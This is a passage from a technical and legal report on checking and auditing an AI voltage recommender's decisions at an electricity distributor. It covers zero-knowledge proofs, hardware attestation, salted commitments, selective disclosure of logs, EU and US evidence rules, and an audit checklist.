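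The proof relies on random checks. Two different straight lines cross at most once. If a cheat commits to the wrong line, and the checker then compares it with the right one at a point chosen at random from a billion, the cheat has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. Proof systems turn a network's additions and multiplications into curves with a similar property. Steps such as ReLU don't fit this form well, so the supplier proves that each input-output pair from such a step appears in an agreed table.

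Proving that a model produced an answer takes much longer than computing the answer. On a machine with 192 processor cores, running GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) took 0.095 seconds, and proving its answer took 147.7 seconds. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) cut the proving time to 30.6 seconds by dividing the model into 12 parts and proving them all at the same time. Each pair of neighbouring parts shares a cryptographic commitment to the values that pass between them, which ensures that the output of one part matches the input of the next.

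The table adds results from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026). Hardware and text length differ between rows, so the table gives only a rough idea of how the time grows.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Time to prove | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | Laptop | 14 seconds | *Jolt Atlas* |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 192 processor cores | 30.6 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
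| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One data-centre graphics chip | 48 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | Server with 2 terabytes of memory | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts | Lim and Yong |

The 48-second figure excludes one-off preparation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for the same proving program and model, so an operator should time a proof on its own hardware before relying on any of these figures. In the fastest result Xia and colleagues list, the vendor of the Attestable system reports proving 53 tokens (pieces of words) a second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

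The 70-billion-parameter result is a spot check that always proves the first and last parts, plus three others chosen at random, so a single false part in the middle has only a 1.9% chance of being checked. An outsider must make the random choice, because a cheat who controls it can keep trying until the sample misses the false part, and each try took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong also don't claim that their proofs hide the weights.

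Smaller models have a problem too. Proof systems need whole numbers, so they prove a converted version of the model. In Lim and Yong's tests on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the converted version and the original chose the same next token about 85% of the time, so a proof about the converted version doesn't show that the original gave the same answer. The distributor can avoid this by using the converted version for live decisions as well.

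A proof made in March, like a re-run in March, can show that model 3.2 turns those 40 values into 11.4, but not that model 3.2 was running at 18:42.

None of the four vendors examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) offered such proofs as a product, but *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) describes a research design for industrial control. Its attack detector predicts the next sensor readings and raises an alarm if the real ones differ too much. The utility commits to the model in advance, and a regulator can later demand a proof for any period. The detector's state at the end of each step has to match its state at the start of the next, so the utility can't hide an alarm by substituting a history that looks more normal. To save time, the program solves the hardest equations outside the proof and proves only that the solutions satisfy them.

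### Which check suits the recommender

The costs below assume that the recommender has no more than 250,000 parameters.

| | Re-running | Attestation of each decision | Zero-knowledge proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | A fraction of a second per decision checked | One hardware signature per decision | About 14 seconds of laptop time per decision proved |
| Delay to the command | None | Probably under a second, or none if the server signs afterwards | None if the proof comes afterwards |
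| What the checker has to trust | The stored files and whoever runs them | The chip's maker, the approved software and the security of the machine | The mathematics, the software and the link between the commitment and the approved model |
| Who sees the weights | Whoever re-runs the model | Nobody new | Nobody new |

Proving all 1,440 decisions a day would take 5.6 hours on a laptop, which is feasible but mostly unnecessary, since hardly anyone will dispute decisions made on an ordinary day. The best routine check is re-running, which the distributor can do every night for a random sample of decisions without special equipment.

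Attestation is worth adding because it is the only one of the three that gives evidence of what was running at the time. Checks at 18:00 and 19:00 provide much of this evidence, even without a signature for every decision. A TPM's signed statement includes a count of restarts, so if the count and the measurements are the same at both checks, nobody restarted the server or loaded another model through the approved software in between.

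A zero-knowledge proof makes sense for the 18:42 decision itself if the supplier refuses to let anyone else run its model. To make this possible, the supplier has to publish its cryptographic commitment to the model when it delivers the model.

### Models that keep learning

So far, version 3.2 has meant one fixed set of weights. Some models keep adjusting their weights after installation, and every adjustment creates a new model with a new hash. There is good reason to allow this, because CISA and its partners warn that models can become less accurate as the plant and its data change. But a manifest for version 3.2 doesn't describe the weights the model has after 40 nights of learning.

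The simplest arrangement is to keep the live model fixed and train a copy. Each night the test server runs a standard set of tests on the copy. If it passes, the server signs a manifest and the copy goes live as version 3.2.1, then 3.2.2, and so on. At 100 kilobytes each, a year of nightly versions takes up less than 40 megabytes, so the distributor can keep them all.

Nobody will review 365 versions a year carefully. The head of network operations can instead approve a rule in advance, for example that no set-point in the tests may move by more than 0.1 kilovolts. The rule must compare each new version with the last one that a person approved, because a drift of 0.01 kilovolts a night would pass a comparison with the previous night's version but add up to 0.4 kilovolts in 40 nights.

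If the live model has to learn every minute, the distributor can save a snapshot every minute, or about 53 gigabytes a year. Saving only the starting weights and the later data takes less space, but an expert would then have to repeat the learning exactly, and small rounding differences can grow during the repeat. The other two checks also get harder, because a start-up measurement covers only the weights that the server loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof needs a new commitment for every version. With *zkSTAR*, the utility has to repeat the whole set-up after each change to the weights.

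A model with fixed weights, such as an LSTM, can still carry memory from one decision to the next. That memory is an input to the next decision, so the record has to include it.

### A faulty sensor passes every check

If sensor 88 reported 10.52 kilovolts when the true voltage was about 10.95, none of the three checks would reveal the error. The re-run would still give 11.4, the TPM would confirm that model 3.2 was loaded, and the zero-knowledge proof would confirm the calculation.

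*VECODI* reads the sensor inside protected code, which stops other software on the device from changing the value before it reaches the model. This doesn't help if the sensor is broken or someone has tampered with the wire. Ramanan and colleagues consider false readings, but their guarantee assumes that the reported values rarely hide an attack that the true values would have revealed. They leave proving how rarely this happens to later work, and they exclude attackers who shift the readings gradually over weeks.

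To catch the fault, the distributor has to compare sensor 88 with another source, such as customers' smart meters on the same feeder or the voltage implied by the substation's reading. The 0.43-kilovolt gap at 18:42 should have been easy to detect, but nothing was checking for it.

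## Showing records to auditors and courts without exposing the model

To settle the cold-store dispute, the example distributor has to show its decision records to outsiders, including the supplier it is arguing with. Those records contain much of what it has been trying to keep secret.

### A log is also a training set

Training a surrogate requires inputs paired with the model's answers, and a decision log is a list of such pairs. The voltage recommender adds one a minute, or 525,600 a year, and a query cap offers no protection once someone has copied the log. The log also reveals more than the substation's behaviour does, because it holds the unrounded answer and the confidence score as well as the set-point. If the recommender were a linear formula with 40 inputs, a thief could solve for it with 41 sufficiently different records. A real controller is more complicated and consecutive minutes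 look alike, so a thief would need many more, but a year's log has plenty, including some from storms and equipment failures.

The inputs are also sensitive in themselves, because they show how the network and its large customers operate.

Settling one dispute rarely requires much of this. The hour around 18:42 contains 60 records, about 0.01% of the year's total. The distributor must prove things about those 60 without handing over the rest.

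### Committing to a value without showing it

The first step is to send witnesses a log that holds only hashes and to keep the readings in a separate store that few people can open. The witnesses' signatures still cover the readings indirectly, through the hashes.

Plain hashes don't hide sensor readings, because anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. If the far-end sensor reports between 10.00 and 12.00 kilovolts in steps of 0.01, there are only 201 values to try. Hashing several readings together adds little protection if someone can work out most of them. A former engineer who can work out 38 of the 40 inputs has only 201 × 201 = 40,401 combinations left, which a laptop can hash in under a second.

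Beshane warns that hash commitments do not keep fields like these confidential. Kao makes every record the same size, because a record's length can reveal what kind of event it describes. But Kao's construction hashes each field without adding random data, so short fields remain guessable.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the recommender generates and hashes together with the value:

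c = H(s ‖ v)

Here v is the reading, s is a 256-bit salt, and c is the commitment that goes into the log. An attacker who doesn't know the salt would have to try 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each reading. To reveal the reading later, the distributor hands over v and s, and the recipient recomputes c. The distributor can't switch to a more convenient reading, because it would have to find a different pair with the same hash.

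Each field needs its own salt, because if the recommender used one salt for everything, revealing a single field would let the reader guess all the others. The salts also need a fixed length. Otherwise, someone could cheat by moving the boundary between salt and value. For example, if the salt ended in 7 and the value was 10.52, they could shorten the salt by one digit and claim the value was 710.52.

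### Revealing a few fields

Suppose each record has 50 fields, made up of the 40 inputs and ten others. The distributor can reveal three of them as follows.

1. When the recommender makes the decision, it commits to each field separately, then hashes the list of 50 commitments. That hash goes into the log.
2. In the dispute, the distributor hands over three values with their salts, plus the other 47 commitments, which take up about 1.5 kilobytes.
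3. The other side recomputes the three commitments, hashes the full list, and checks that the result belongs to the log that the witnesses signed.

The cold store's owner could learn the time, the command and the measured voltage in this way without seeing any of the inputs.

However, selective disclosure can mislead. The distributor could reveal that 11.4 kilovolts was within the equipment limits but omit that it exceeded the automatic band. The list of field names should therefore be public and in a fixed order, so that the owner can see which fields are missing and ask a court to order their disclosure.

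### Split access and supervised inspection

Some disputes need whole records. The distributor can encrypt its archive and divide the key so that nobody can open the archive alone. Suppose the key is 7. The distributor draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, then picks three points on it: 10 at step one, 13 at step two and 16 at step three. It keeps the first point, gives the second to the supplier and the third to the regulator, and erases the key. Any two holders can draw the line and trace it back to 7, but one point alone fits any starting value. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. Because two shares are enough, the supplier can't block an investigation by losing its own.

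An expert who also needs the model can work on a computer without a network connection, in a room that the supplier supervises. To explain the 11.4, the expert changes one input at a time, which gives 41 answers for 40 inputs. A thief could use the same 41 answers to copy a linear model, so the notes should stay in the room, and the expert should take out only the conclusions that the court asked for. If the supplier won't accept even this, a zero-knowledge proof can replace the re-run.

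| Reader | What they need | What they can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Witness | Signed summaries | All contents |
| Cold store's owner | Time, command, approval, measured voltage | Inputs, confidence score |
| Supplier | Full records for the disputed hour | The rest of the year; customers' names |
| Auditor | Full records for a sample, on the distributor's premises | Copies to take away |
| Court's expert | Full records and a supervised run of the model | Network access |

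### Deleting contents and keeping the chain

The distributor can delete old readings and keep their hashes, so the log can still be checked. But it also has to delete the salts, in backups as well as the main store. Otherwise, someone could recover a deleted reading by trying each of the 201 possible values against its hash.

Storing a separate random salt for every field would take about 840 megabytes a year. The recommender can instead derive all of a day's salts from one secret key for that day, using a one-way calculation so that revealing a salt doesn't reveal the key. Deleting the key then deletes all of that day's salts. Before deleting it, staff must copy out the values and salts of any record in dispute.

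Racioppi suggests that commitments let an operator disclose sensitive values later without keeping personal data in bulk. But a commitment can only be used to check a value, so someone still has to keep the values that might matter. How long to keep them is partly a legal question.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan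 on another delay.

The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A tool used solely for tasks like performance optimisation or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* put demand forecasting and cybersecurity monitoring outside the high-risk class, so the distributor's forecaster and intrusion detector are probably exempt. The examples are less clear about software that detects anomalies in grid data. They classify one such system as high-risk because it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. They exempt another because an operator checks its findings, although operators would presumably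 check the first system's findings too.

The voltage recommender is harder to classify because the supplier could call it an optimisation tool. It probably qualifies under the amended definition, unless some separate protection would have kept customers safe. Too high a voltage can start a fire, and on 12 January the equipment limits allowed a set-point that sent 256 volts to a customer.

It could still escape the rules in two ways. First, the Commission's draft guidelines cover only operators that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The Commission wrote that draft before the amendment became law, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. Second, the European Union exempted systems in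 service before December 2027 until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't expressly require the recommender's 40 inputs to be logged. The supplier and the distributor must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The supplier must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

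None of the articles on logs mentions signatures, witnesses or non-repudiation. Taken alone, they would allow logs to be kept in a plain file that an administrator can edit, although the Act has separate cybersecurity requirements.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The outer limit is normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

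The directive treats software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Retraining a recommender might count as such a change.

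It would not help the cold store's owner much, because it compensates natural persons and excludes property used only for professional purposes. The owner would have to rely on a contract or on national negligence law. A household on the same feeder whose freezer burned out could use the directive, and possibly against the distributor as well as the supplier. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the French network operator Enedis, that a distributor that changes electricity's voltage counts as its producer. (That ruling interpreted the old directive.)

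The household would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. But once the household presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes these presumptions as rebuttable, so the defendant can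 still bring evidence against them, and a good decision record is the obvious source.

A supplier that refuses to show any records could therefore lose on the question of defect. It has a much better argument that wider disclosure is disproportionate if it can produce the records for the disputed hour, with the remaining fields hidden but checkable.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws, and they have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that the published drafts already differed on how much a defendant must disclose.

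The distributor could reasonably keep all full records for three years, moving them to the split-key archive after six months. It could then keep for ten years only those that involved an approval, a rule breach or a complaint. If someone threatens to sue, the distributor has to stop deleting the relevant records at once.

### Timestamps and North American grid rules

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp gives the correct date and time and that the data it covers are intact. A court can't reject other timestamps merely because they are not qualified, but whoever relies on one has to prove it is sound. Amendments in 2024 added a similar presumption for qualified electronic ledgers, covering the order and integrity of their entries. The regulation doesn't require a grid operator to timestamp its decisions.

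In North America, the reliability corporation NERC writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage bulk system, which would mostly not apply to a local distributor. CIP-007 requires the operators it covers to record logins and detected malicious code, and the more important control centres to keep those logs for 90 days. CIP-015, a newer standard that US regulators approved in June 2025, requires operators to protect network-monitoring data against unauthorised deletion or modification. That is closer to requiring a tamper-evident log, but it concerns network traffic and doesn't require evidence that would convince an outsider.

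None of these European or North American rules requires non-repudiation for an automated decision, so the distributor has to require it in the purchase contract, for example by citing the level 4 requirement of IEC 62443.

### How courts treat machine records

A court has to decide whether the record is what its owner says it is, which lawyers call authentication, and whether the machine that produced it was reliable. Hashes and witnesses help mainly with authentication. Calibration certificates, test results and maintenance logs help with reliability, and the distributor would need them to show that sensor 88 was reliable.

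In US federal courts, a party can authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing, or certify a copy of a file by comparing hashes, usually without testifying in either case. A draft Rule 707, which the federal courts' rules committee published for comment in August 2025, would require machine-generated conclusions offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard that applies to expert testimony.

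Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. Since then, courts have presumed that it was unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office used figures from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

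The Ministry of Justice called for evidence in January 2025 on changing the presumption in criminal cases, so a party should check the current rule before relying on it. Even where the presumption applies, it is a weak substitute for a good record, because an opponent may defeat it by finding one documented fault.

### When the maker holds the data

Finding that fault is difficult if the other side has the only copy of the data. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed one person standing beside a parked car and seriously injured another.

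The car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla within minutes, but the company told the victims' side that it did not have the data. The victims' expert later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied hiding it deliberately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

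The verdict doesn't show how much the missing data influenced the jury. But the victims could use the data only because a second copy had survived in the car. In the cold-store dispute, the controller's own list of commands and the customer's meter readings could serve as similar backup evidence, if someone saves them before new entries overwrite the old ones.

### How much to disclose

The argument for fuller disclosure is that the injured side can't ask for records it doesn't know exist. As Chambers puts it, manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure. This imbalance has long held back claims about complex technology. A single record may also be too little to reveal a pattern. If sensor 88 had been reading low for six weeks, the 18:42 record alone would make a long-standing fault look like bad luck.

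There are reasons for secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment. Kao argues that operators need to give regulators a trail they can check while protecting personal information, internal model details and proprietary algorithms. The log would also be useful to a saboteur, and a court order can't make the opposing party's staff forget what they have read.

The pattern argument is a good reason to let an independent expert search months of records under supervision, but a much weaker reason to give the opposing company a copy. The distributor should offer a supervised search early, before a judge who knows less about its network has to set the terms.

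### An audit checklist

An auditor can check every hash instead of a sample, because checking a whole year of them takes only seconds. The public keys must come from outside the log, since a forger can store a matching key beside a forged signature.

Checking the contents of records takes longer, so the auditor checks only a sample. If 1% of records are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. The chance that it includes one particular record, such as the 18:42 decision, is only 0.06%, so the auditor should also check every record that involved an approval, an override, a failed rule check, a model change or a complaint. The auditor must choose the random sample after the witnesses have signed the log, so that nobody can alter the chosen records before the signing.

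| Records | What to recompute or compare | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | Every hash and summary, against the witnesses' own copies | Any mismatch, or two versions of one summary |
| All | 1,440 decisions a day; decisions against the controller's list of commands | An unexplained gap, or a command without a decision |
| Every change outside the automatic band | Signature, certificate, mandate, and the set-points approved and sent | Approval missing, late, or for a different set-point |
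| 300 random records and all the exceptional ones | Commitments, from the stored values and salts | A wrong value, or contents missing before their deletion date |
| The same sample | The approved model's unrounded answer | A difference of more than one volt |
| The same sample | Sensor readings, against a second source | A gap above the agreed limit that nobody had flagged |
| 20 records past their deletion date | Search of the main store and backups | Values or salts that still exist |

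If a re-run fails, the auditor should repeat it on the spare server before reporting the failure, because a different processor or software version may have caused it. If a hash check fails, staff should copy the log and the witnesses' summaries before anyone tries to repair the log. If even one of 525,600 records has been altered, the auditor should report a failure, not a 99.9998% pass rate.
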